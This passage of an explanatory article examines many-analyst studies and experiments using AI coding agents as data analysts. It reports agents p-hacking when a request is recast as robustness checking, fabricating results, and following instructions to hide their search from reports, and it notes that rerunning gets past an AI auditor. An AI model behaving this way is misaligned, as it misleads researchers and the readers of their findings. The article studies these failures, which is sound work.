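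The finance study offers better evidence for the criticism. The nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points for "market efficiency", an abstract idea that each team had to turn into something it could calculate. It was 1.2 percentage points for clients' share of trading volume, which needs far less interpretation because every trade in the data is labeled as being for a client or not. A precise question seems to remove much of the disagreement, but 38 teams still reported a trend in clients' share that differed significantly from the median, even after a strict correction for the number of teams.

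Vague questions are also normal in research. Anyone reading an answer to "Did the course raise test scores?", for example, needs to know how the analyst interpreted the question.

### Whether teams found what they wanted to find

Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among experts with honest intentions. They found little connection between analysts' prior beliefs and their results. Breznau and colleagues likewise found that teams' results were not significantly associated with their attitudes toward immigration or their belief in the hypothesis.

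Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed the same 1,253 estimates and reached a different conclusion. Before the original analysis began, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. Pro-immigration teams were more likely to find that immigration increases support for social programs, and anti-immigration teams were more likely to find that it reduces support. The two groups' average standardized estimates differed by 0.085 (p = 0.008) after adjustment for team size and the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. Because most estimates were close to zero, this difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

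Combinations of five choices accounted for 68% of this gap, or 54% with a different measure of the teams' views:

- whether to combine the survey questions into a single outcome
- whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly change
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for people in the same country and year giving similar answers
- whether to include all the available countries
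- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of analytic choices that gave the most negative results on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Other participants, who rated each team's design without seeing its results, gave moderate teams the highest scores.

Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed this because it held specifications constant. If a team's views affect its results through the specification it chooses, comparing teams with the same specification hides the effect. In the same way, a study of the mathematics course would find no benefit if it compared only people who had learned the same amount. This argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain why the two papers differ. The 2022 paper also reported simple correlations that did not hold specifications constant, and none was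 significant. The unadjusted averages in the reanalysis were also close, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, criticized that adjustment. The reanalysis coded disciplines in a way that left some categories with only one team, which then had no other team in its category to be compared with. According to their comment, this effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and including them made the association insignificant. Using the 2022 paper's outcome and weights also made it insignificant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes the comment at length, reports that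 the association was insignificant in 81 of Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 models. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error false and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. Their original paper had included a robustness check of 883 models, 88% of which showed a significant association at the looser threshold of 0.10. Both sides ran many specifications on the same data but reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers choose specifications to suit their views. Each side chose which models to include, so counting the significant ones can't show which side is right.

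This association is weak evidence because it depends on how one codes the disciplines of four teams, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau call their findings exploratory. The researchers' views were not randomly assigned, so something else about those teams could explain the difference. The experiment also did not record the models that teams tried and discarded, so even a robust association would not show whether teams had searched for the answer they preferred or had sincerely judged certain designs to be better.

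## How much AI analysts differ from one another and from human teams

An experimenter can control what an AI analyst is told, but can't choose the views that human teams bring to a study. In the experiments below, the prompt didn't ask for a particular result and, with one partial exception, didn't state a belief. Differences between runs therefore come from the model itself and from the choices that the question leaves open.

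A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it picks each successive piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations. In an analysis with dozens of steps, an early choice, such as which column to use, can change everything after it.

### Did trading volume rise or fall?

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, adapted the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues. They ran Claude Code 150 times, 100 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 with its more expensive Opus 4.6. Every run had the same data, about 7 billion rows covering every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The agent had to propose a measure for each of six market features, estimate its average yearly change and discuss the result in a written report. The median run took 53 minutes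 and cost about $3. Gao and Xiao isolated each run's workspace because agents had read one another's reports in trials without that protection.

One of the six questions was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" In 90 runs the agent measured volume in dollars and found a rise of about 6.1% a year. In the other 60 it counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both answers are correct, because the price of a SPY share rose steeply over the decade and the dollar value of trading grew even as fewer shares were traded. The median of all 150 estimates was a rise of 5.8%, but only because more runs used dollars. If 16 of the 90 dollar runs had counted shares instead, the median would have been a fall.

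The nonstandard error, or interquartile range, was 10.7 percentage points for volume, but only 0.25 points among the runs that measured volume in dollars and 0.11 among those that measured it in shares. The table shows the same breakdown for all six features.

| Feature of the market | Median yearly change | Nonstandard error (percentage points) | Most influential choice | Variance explained by that choice |
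|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Whether to ignore plus and minus signs in the measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.2% | 0.4 | Whether to take logarithms | 88% |
| Realized spread | 4.8% | 5.3 | How much weight to give large trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.1% | 0.5 | Whether to take logarithms | 21% |
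| Price impact (how far trading moves prices) | −10.3% | 10.3 | Which of three measures to use | 62% |

As with the human teams, the AI runs agreed more when the question was precise. The instructions defined the quoted spread, and all 150 runs found that it had fallen. The definitions of volume, market efficiency and price impact were left open. The instructions also defined the realized spread, but they didn't specify whether a trade of ten shares should count as much as a trade of ten thousand, and the estimates still varied widely.

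Some influential choices are also hard for a reader to notice. Many runs measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, how well one price movement predicts the next. The median change was +1.6% a year among runs that ignored the sign of the autocorrelation and −0.6% among those that kept it.

*When AI Analysts Disagree*, which treats these 150 runs as a pilot study, compares the spread of their estimates (the nonstandard error) with the standard errors they reported. The nonstandard error was between 0.6 and 15 times the median run's standard error, and more than three times as large for four of the six features. The confidence interval in a single AI-written report can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty. In the human finance study, this ratio stayed below three, but the two studies covered mostly different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that agents vary more than people.

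### The model as an analytic choice

Sonnet and Opus had different defaults. Sonnet measured market efficiency by autocorrelation in 87% of runs, while Opus always used the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals. For the quoted spread, Opus took logarithms in 86% of runs and Sonnet in 10%. For volume, Opus used dollars in 80% of runs, while Sonnet's runs were evenly split. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six features.

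The follow-up paper repeated the first stage with 35 runs of OpenAI's Codex. The agent counted shares in 34 of them, and the nonstandard error for volume was 1.7 percentage points instead of 10.7. A researcher who used only Codex would have had little reason to suspect that the question had a second answer. On the quoted spread, where the question was clear, the two companies' agents had the same median, a fall of 6.2% a year.

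Choosing a model is therefore an analytic decision, and so is running it again. Because Sonnet split evenly on volume, a user who wanted to report a rise would need two runs on average, at roughly $3 each. The user wouldn't have to write a leading prompt or change any code. The chosen report would accurately describe the analysis behind it, and nothing in that run's files would show that the user had discarded another run.

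### After peer review and after seeing the best papers

The human finance teams' estimates had moved closer together after feedback, and Gao and Xiao tested whether agents' estimates would too. Two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, scored and commented on each report, and the agent then revised its work. In response, 42% of agents changed a measure and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point, but the nonstandard error did not fall for any of the six features. On volume, 41% of agents moved toward the overall median and 40% moved away from it.

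One explanation is that each agent received different comments and so changed its analysis in a different way. It is also unclear whether a good review should have reduced the spread. If "volume" has two legitimate meanings, a reviewer should ask the agent to say which one it used, which would not change the estimates. The experiment measured agreement, so it can't show whether the reports got better.

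Each agent then read the five highest-rated reports and could revise once more. The nonstandard error for volume fell from 0.25 at the start to 0.007 among agents using dollars, and from 0.11 to 0.001 among those counting shares. Gao and Xiao say such gaps narrowed by 80–99% "within converging measure families", where a family is all runs using the same kind of measure.

That summary omits the families that did not converge. Among runs using the variance ratio, the spread almost quadrupled because some agents copied a signed version of the measure from the top papers and others copied an unsigned one. Across all 150 runs, the spread shrank for three features, stayed the same for volume, and grew for market efficiency and volatility. The 47.2% narrowing among the human finance teams covers every team, so it isn't comparable with the 80–99% figure.

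On the volume question, agents seem to have imitated the papers they read rather than learned from them. Of the five top papers, two measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the papers had contained a convincing argument for one measure, agents should have moved toward it instead of switching in both directions.

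The case is less clear where the top papers mostly agreed. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact. All 84 agents already using that measure kept it, and 58 of the 60 using the main alternative switched to it. An analyst with no strong view might reasonably defer to well-rated work. Agents also picked up a sensible adjustment from the top papers, as the share that treated 2020 and 2022 as unusual years for volatility rose from 1% to 96%. But AI reviewers had chosen those papers, so the reviewers' own defaults may have spread to the other agents. Either way, agreement among agents that have read the same top papers adds little evidence that they are right.

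### GPT-5.2 on the finance teams' own task

Gao and Xiao had no human results for their version of the task. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, made a direct comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the original six hypotheses 158 times. The stock exchange's confidentiality rules barred them from showing the model the trading data, so it wrote code from a description of the files. They ran the code themselves and sent it back only if it failed or left results missing. The model therefore could not adjust its analysis to suit an estimate it had seen, so none of the variation between runs came from reacting to results.

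The table compares the spread of results across the 158 runs with the spread across the 164 human teams. The last two columns show the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which includes more of the unusual results. All figures are in percentage points a year.

| Feature of the market | Nonstandard error, humans | Nonstandard error, GPT-5.2 | 10th–90th percentile range, humans | 10th–90th percentile range, GPT-5.2 |
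|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realized spread | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Realized spread on client orders | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of client orders that are market orders | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

Huang and colleagues describe the AI results as markedly less dispersed than the human teams' results. That is true for five of the six features when dispersion is measured by the wider range, but for only three when it is measured by the nonstandard error. The main difference is that GPT-5.2 produced fewer extreme results. Its largest estimate for market efficiency was a rise of 213% a year, while one human team reported 74,491%.

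GPT-5.2's analyses also used a much narrower range of methods than the human teams' did. The paper reports choices in detail for two features, market efficiency and clients' share of volume. For both, every run fitted a trend line to the measure, while only about 36% of human teams did. About 60% of teams averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next. No run removed or capped outliers, although about a third of human teams did. GPT-5.2 almost never worked with daily figures, which about a third of teams used. Each of its choices also tended to predict the others better than a human team's did. Three earlier OpenAI models behaved similarly.

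Some of this uniformity is an improvement, because it kept GPT-5.2 from averaging daily percentage changes, which creates false trends. The default of never checking for outliers is harder to defend. GPT-5.2's narrower range of results was also not always centered on the human one. Its median for market efficiency was −0.2% a year, compared with −1.1% for the teams. Huang and colleagues use "AI errors" to mean departures from the human distribution, and they take no position on which side is right. Weak human teams don't seem to explain the gap, since the eight best teams had medians close to those of the whole group, though eight is a small number.

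The exception in the table, the share of client orders that are market orders, probably reflects mistakes. At least a tenth of the runs produced estimates of this share rising by 120% a year or more, a rate no share could sustain for long. When Huang and colleagues recalculated each result with common code, using the choices they had recorded for that run, the nonstandard error for this feature fell to zero. The extra spread must have come from something not on their list of choices, and errors are a likely source when a model writes code for data it can't see.

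Analysts can make different choices and still get similar results. For clients' share of volume, GPT-5.2 measured volume in euros about half the time and in contracts the other half, a more even split than among the human teams. The estimates barely differed, although the same kind of choice had reversed the answer for SPY. Price affects clients' trades and everyone else's alike, so it largely cancels out when calculating a share.

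### Claude Code and Codex on the immigration data

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the data from the study by Breznau and colleagues to test the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the runs with 20 of the original teams, drawn at random. In each run, the agent wrote a research plan, then the code, then a conclusion, without human help. The figures here come from runs with a neutral prompt, though the study also tried prompts that stated a belief or asked for supportive results. The percentages weight each team or run equally.

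| | 20 human teams | 20 Claude Code runs | 20 Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Not significantly different from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

In all three groups, most estimates were not significant. Only two of the Claude Code runs and three of the Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The main difference is that Claude Code rarely produced a significant positive estimate, so its significant results favored the hypothesis by five to one, while those of the human teams were split nearly evenly. Someone who collected only Claude Code's significant estimates would therefore get one-sided results, even though nobody had asked for them.

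Claude Code produced about three times as many specifications as either of the other groups, but this overstates how much more it explored. Many of its specifications were repeated checks on one preferred model, and one group of 18 was identical on every recorded choice. The number of specifications per run ranged from 14 to 107 for Claude Code and from 2 to 58 for Codex.

To measure how similar the analyses were, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 yes-or-no decisions for each specification. For each pair of specifications, they divided the number of decisions marked "yes" in both by the number marked "yes" in at least one, so identical specifications score 1. The median score was 0.70 for two Codex specifications, about 0.45 for two human ones, and similar to the human figure for two from Claude Code. For pairs from different groups, the median was 0.45 for humans and Codex, 0.38 for humans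 and Claude Code, and 0.55 for Claude Code and Codex. A Claude Code analysis and a Codex analysis were therefore typically more alike than two human analyses, even though competing companies built the two agents.

No agent's specification exactly matched a human one, and none scored above 0.75 when compared with one. This is less striking than it sounds because Alizadeh and colleagues used text-matching software to extract decisions from the agents' code and output, but took the human decisions from the original study's records. Any inconsistency between the two methods would make an exact match less likely.

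The agents varied more than the teams in some choices and less in others. Claude Code often fitted both linear regressions and logistic regressions, which are designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Its main analysis usually put both measures of immigration, the share of immigrants and the yearly change, in the same model, which none of the 342 human specifications did. But a quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. Half the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published analysis. Both agents rarely included all available countries, which was one of the choices that Borjas and Breznau linked to researchers' views on immigration.

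In the immigration results, recorded decisions explained 22% of the variation among estimates within a Codex run, but only 2% within a human team and about 1% within a Claude Code run. In most of this work, no single choice accounts for the disagreement the way the choice between dollars and shares did for trading volume. The overall similarity between agents and humans should be treated with some caution because the agents could search the web, where the original study and its findings are public. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also reports estimates ranging from negative to positive, so disagreement over the direction of an effect is not limited to the immigration dataset.

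### Red cards and repeated prompts

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave Codex the soccer data that Silberzahn's 29 teams had analyzed. In each of 100 runs, the agent rated the evidence that darker-skinned players get more red cards, from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes. Three data scientists rated the 29 human reports on the same scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings for each report. The score was above 50, which counted as a yes, for 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs. With only 29 human reports, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

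The agent's scores formed two tight clusters, around 70 and around 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. This may be partly because the agent rated its own work once, whereas the human scores were averages of three people's ratings, and averaging tends to produce more scores in the middle of the scale.

This study is the partial exception mentioned at the start. The 100 runs combined five small changes to the task, such as replacing column names with generic labels, and in 40 runs the prompt stated a strong belief that the answer was yes or no. The type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in scores on each dataset, so the stated beliefs probably had little effect on the comparison. A bigger concern is that the original study is well known, so its conclusion may have been in the model's training data.

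Cui and Alexander (2026) studied a more routine task in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. Twelve yearly files listed people appointed to public bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The model had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organization and year, and test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. They tried six models from three companies at several settings, ten times per combination, for a total of 480 attempts. Unlike full AI analysts, the models wrote code without seeing its output.

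One of those settings, the temperature, controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text. At zero, it should nearly always pick the most likely one, but ten identical requests still did not always give the same result. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but the estimated slopes differed in size and even in direction, and a few attempts gave results that would have counted as significant.

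The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander traced mainly to data preparation. Models differed, for example, in how they sorted tied records, which changed who counted as a first appointment, and in how they handled records with no organization name. Few researchers would report such details in a paper. Breznau and colleagues suspected that similar small, unnoticed decisions explained much of the unexplained variation in their own study.

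### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred opinions

Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among AI runs is a plausible lower limit on the spread among people. They argue that human analysts would also differ on any choice where runs of the same model differ, because people also vary in training, incentives and habits. Much of the evidence fits this view, as agents varied less than people in how they modeled trends, whether they cleaned the data and which countries they included, and they produced fewer absurd results.

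But the limit doesn't always hold. GPT-5.2 varied five times as much as the human teams on clients' market orders, and Claude Code often used a combination of immigration measures that no sampled team had tried. Agents can also make coding errors that people with access to the data would catch, so someone needs to read the code before concluding that a wide spread among agents means the question is ambiguous.

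A narrow spread is harder to interpret. Runs in sealed workspaces can't copy one another, but they share the same training and defaults. Repeating a model is like having one analyst redo the work with no memory of earlier attempts. Averaging many runs smooths out random differences but leaves the model's own tendencies in place.

A standard formula for grouped data gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the choice of model accounts for a share ρ of the variance in estimates, then *n* runs of one model are worth about

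*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

analysts picked independently. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, whether the model was Sonnet or Opus explained 13% of the variance for market efficiency and 45% for the quoted spread. At those values, 100 runs of one model are worth about seven independent analysts in the first case and about two in the second. Adding runs barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ. These figures are probably too generous, because they come from two models made by the same company and miss whatever the two have in common.

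Newer models still differ in this way. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave several of them simulated stock returns and asked for a forecasting model that would beat the historical average. They could also answer that none would. Two runs of the same AI model on the same data reached different verdicts 12–20% of the time. In 110 datasets with nothing to predict, GPT-6.1 Terra reported success in 44%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%. If ten runs of Terra all report success, the agreement may be due more to how little evidence Terra requires than to the data.

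Using models from several companies helps, as the Codex results on trading volume show, but it doesn't make the analysts independent. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude runs estimated a trend by regression, and so did all 158 GPT-5.2 runs for the features reported in detail. The instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged regression, but the human teams had similar instructions and most of them averaged percentage changes instead. A researcher who combined all 308 AI runs would not have seen the method most human teams used. That method is often poor, so the omission did little harm here, but the researcher couldn't have known that from the agreement among the runs.

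## What happens when an AI analyst is asked for a significant result

A researcher whose mathematics course came out at p = 0.08 can rerun the agent and hope for a lower p-value, or tell the agent that they need a significant result. The agent might then refuse, try different analyses until one gives a significant result, or do the same analysis it would have done anyway. Experiments have produced all three responses, sometimes from the same agent, depending on how the user words the request and how many choices the task leaves open.

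### Refusals and how requests get past them

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* They gave the two agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, so an agent that reported a large, clear effect had probably searched for it. The four studies used different research designs, one of them a randomized trial. They framed the research in two ways, applied four levels of pressure for significance, and ran ten sessions for each combination of study, framing, pressure and agent, for a total of 640.

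According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and under a direct request for significant results, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. They stopped refusing when a prompt described the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty. The agents then worked systematically through specifications, and they inflated the estimates more when the research design was more flexible.

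The recast request works because it resembles good practice. A careful analyst might run all 720 regressions and report the full range of results to show how much the mathematics-course result depends on analytic choices. A p-hacker might run the same regressions and report only the favorable end of that range. An agent that reacts to words such as "significant" will refuse the blunt request and accept the recast one, although both lead to the same code.

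The stability under direct requests may also be partly due to the choice of studies. All four were published, so the agents could have encountered the original null results in training, which would not be possible with a researcher's own unpublished data.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a different task, checking published findings using the original data and code. A prompt that pushed the agents toward confirming the published result raised Claude Code's overall accuracy slightly, from 93.4% to 94.1%, and Codex's from 62.1% to 74.1%. But on tasks where the data or code was missing and the correct response was to report that, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy did not fall because aiming for the published number helps whenever that number is reproducible. The paper describes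 the behavior as "specification search laundered through the language of analytical robustness".

Refusals can also weaken over a conversation. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test that asked models to help with research fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once, but did worse in more realistic back-and-forth exchanges. Grok-4 resisted some requests, but in one case wrote a machine-learning paper with invented benchmark results.

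Fabrication should be easier for a model to recognize than p-hacking, since each regression in a p-hacked series may be defensible on its own. A user might ask an agent to leave out the outliers, then add a control, then look only at people over 40, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. This is p-hacking, but none of the requests mentions significance, so the agent has no obvious reason to refuse them.

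### Five personas and three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu varied the pressure on AI analysts across 4,946 runs, using three datasets. The first was the soccer data on red cards and skin color. The second came from a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the hypothesis was that the assistance makes tasks take longer. The third was the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions more in line with their stated ideology.

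The prompt specified the estimand in each case, so analysts could not disagree merely because they had answered different questions. They still chose how to clean the data, which controls to include and which statistical model to fit. The analysts ran on four language models released in 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B.

Each run used one of five personas, or sets of instructions for approaching the task. The standard persona was neutral. The negative one told the agent to regard the hypothesis as probably false, and the positive one told it to start out convinced that the hypothesis was true. The two confirmation-seeking personas told the agent to search exhaustively and lead with the most supportive analysis it could defend, without making up data. The milder of these asked the agent to present its work as exploratory. The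 stronger one, which is the only one that clearly asks for p-hacking, told it to achieve support by whatever means and keep that purpose out of its report.

All four models judged the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the strongly confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, and this held in all three datasets. The gap was 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming trial. Most of it came from explicit instructions to search. The negative and positive personas, which held opposite beliefs but were not told to search, differed much less.

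The p-values moved in the same way. In the trial and the soccer data, both confirmation-seeking personas reported lower p-values than the others, while the negative and positive personas' p-values were almost the same as the neutral persona's. In the survey, p-values were widely scattered for all five personas and differed little between them. Some of the drop may come from Bertran and colleagues' conversion of every p-value to a one-sided version, which halves it if the estimate points in the predicted direction. The confirmation-seeking instructions told agents to use one-sided tests, so any agent that reported a one-sided p-value would have had it halved a second time.

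Nobody knows the true effect in any of these datasets, so the gaps measure how far instructions can move a verdict, not how often findings are false. A skeptical analyst can also wrongly dismiss a real effect. But two users with the same data and question could get opposite answers by giving the AI different instructions.

These agents ran the kind of search that Asher and colleagues' agents had refused to run when asked directly. The difference in models may explain part of this contrast. The confirmation-seeking instructions also gave a respectable reason for the search, describing it as a stress test of how far the data could support the hypothesis. In both experiments, the large shifts followed a request that explicitly asked for a search and gave an acceptable purpose for it.

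### What the AI auditor removed

In trial runs, some agents wrote confident reports of invented results, and others recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run, including code and intermediate output. The auditor scored each run on 13 criteria, such as whether the analysis targeted the specified estimand and whether the conclusion followed from the results. About a third of the runs failed the audit, leaving 3,303. The table shows the percentage that failed for each model and persona.

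| Model | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
| All models | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

Sonnet had the lowest failure rate under neutral instructions, at 5%, but failed almost half the time under the strongest pressure. Haiku's rate rose only from 29% to 32%. Haiku may have searched less for a significant result than the other models did, or the auditor may have been worse at noticing when it searched.

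Removing the runs that the auditor rejected narrowed the gap between personas, but the accepted runs still favored the hypothesis more often when the instructions had asked for support. The removal had a large effect on the two personas told to search, especially in the programming trial, and little effect on the other three. The auditor flagged specification search and overstated conclusions far more often in the runs it rejected than in those it accepted.

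This filter was also stricter than most real ones. The auditor could read everything the agent had tried, while a journal's reviewers usually see a paper and perhaps the final code. A determined user can also run the agent again. At the average failure rate for the strongest persona, it takes 2.3 attempts to get one accepted analysis, and even with Qwen3 Coder it takes about six. In a little under 1% of analyses, an agent confused which direction of effect would support the hypothesis, and the auditor did not reliably catch the error.

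### How much room the research design leaves

A randomized trial should leave less room for a search than an observational study, where people are not randomly assigned to groups. If the mathematics course had no lottery and people simply enrolled, they would probably differ from non-enrollees in earlier test scores, age, schooling and motivation, and the analyst would have to adjust for these differences. This approach is called selection on observables because it works only if the data record every relevant difference between the groups.

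In this setting, a control variable can move the estimate by a large amount. Let γ be the number of points by which the later score rises for each extra point on the earlier test, and let *d* be the difference between the two groups' average earlier scores. An analyst who leaves out the earlier test changes the estimated effect by

γ × *d*

If γ is 0.5 and the people who enrolled were already 4 points ahead, leaving out the earlier test adds 2 points to the estimate, however many people took part. If a lottery decides who enrolls, *d* differs from zero only by chance. With two groups of 100, it would typically be about 1.7 points, so leaving out the test would move the estimate by about 0.85 points. With two groups of 10,000, the estimate would move by less than 0.1 points. A larger sample therefore limits how far a search through control variables can move the estimate in a trial, but not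 in an observational study.

Other observational designs lie in between. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost an election. The analyst chooses how close to the cutoff a case must be and what shape of curve to fit on each side. A difference-in-differences design compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group, and the analyst chooses the comparison group and the years. Asher and colleagues included one study of each kind, along with the randomized trial and a study that relied on selection on observables. They found that inflation followed the flexibility of the design, which fits this reasoning.

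Bertran and colleagues found the largest gap between personas in the randomized trial and the smallest in the observational survey, which seems to contradict the expectation that trials are less flexible. They suggest that the gaps differed because the underlying effects differed in strength. A support rate counts how often a verdict changes, which depends on how close the evidence was to the threshold at the start. In the original mathematics-course example, which started at p = 0.08, one added control was enough to reverse the verdict. A dataset that starts at p = 0.6 could allow much larger changes in the estimate and still never produce a significant result. The 66-point gap in the trial therefore doesn't show that trials are more flexible, but it does show that randomization doesn't guarantee protection against steering.

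A detailed specification limits an AI analyst's choices more directly. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's. However, the researchers did not also pressure the analysts to find support for the hypothesis, so the test doesn't show whether an analyst would keep to a plan that its user disliked.

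### Later models asked for a compelling finding

Randomization also leaves an analyst free to choose which outcome to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants. The data contained nine outcomes, such as earnings, psychological distress and debt, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, working in Codex, for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Their prompt did not mention significance, and it encouraged the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the result.

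Luna reported a p-value below 0.05 in 97 of 99 datasets. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, testing each once and reporting the lowest p-value would give a false-positive rate of 60%, so the choice of outcome alone can't explain Luna's result. Luna could also choose the sample and the exact regression, and those choices presumably account for much of the difference.

The chosen analyses were sound in themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' code on new datasets with no effect, it produced significant results 4.1–5.9% of the time, about the 5% expected at a 0.05 threshold. The distortion came from using the same data to choose the analysis and test it. The researchers confirmed this by giving fresh copies of Luna random subsets of each dataset. Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the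 reported one, but in only 0.3% of the others.

More capable models did somewhat better, though not well. On simulated data without real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. The problem also appeared with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three studies published in leading economics journals and either shuffled who was recorded as receiving the treatment or added an imaginary treatment, so that the treatment could not have had an effect. Luna reported significance in 99 of the 102 resulting datasets.

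These rates reflect both the request and the unusual freedom that came with it, so they don't isolate the effect of either. In Liu's forecasting experiment, which did not ask for a compelling result, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly reported success in 16% of datasets with nothing to predict. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap between 16% and 88% suggests that a model's error rate on one kind of request is a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

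An agent that labels its finding exploratory hasn't p-hacked in the strict sense, but the p-value it reports is still wrong. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had considered. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this correction did not restore valid error rates, because the agents had also used the data to decide which analyses to count.

Asking for a significant result made the analysis worse even when the program had a real effect. In another set of simulations, the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points after 12 months, which also improved hours, earnings and enrollment in training. Luna reported a significant result in all 99 datasets, but in 12 of them it had picked an outcome that the program did not affect. On new data, its chosen analyses reached significance 67.9% of the time on average, compared with 78.8% for a plain test of employment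 fixed in advance. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, Luna picked an unaffected outcome only once, and the gap between the two rates almost disappeared.

The contrast between explicit pressure and mild framing therefore needs care. A request for a "compelling" finding sounds much gentler than an order to search for support, but it still specifies the kind of result the agent should return. A stated opinion doesn't specify a result, and in a separate test Luna ignored the political views that Gunsilius and colleagues assigned to it.

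The agent also needs data to search through. Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of results instead of data, and in one condition told it to make the most persuasive case for their importance. A second model rated only 5 of 480 responses across all conditions as making the results look better than they were. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 responses to the prompt for a persuasive case misjudged the results, but mostly by being too confident that there was no effect. Pressure can still change a conclusion without a new estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's verdicts on the immigration data shifted while its estimates barely changed.

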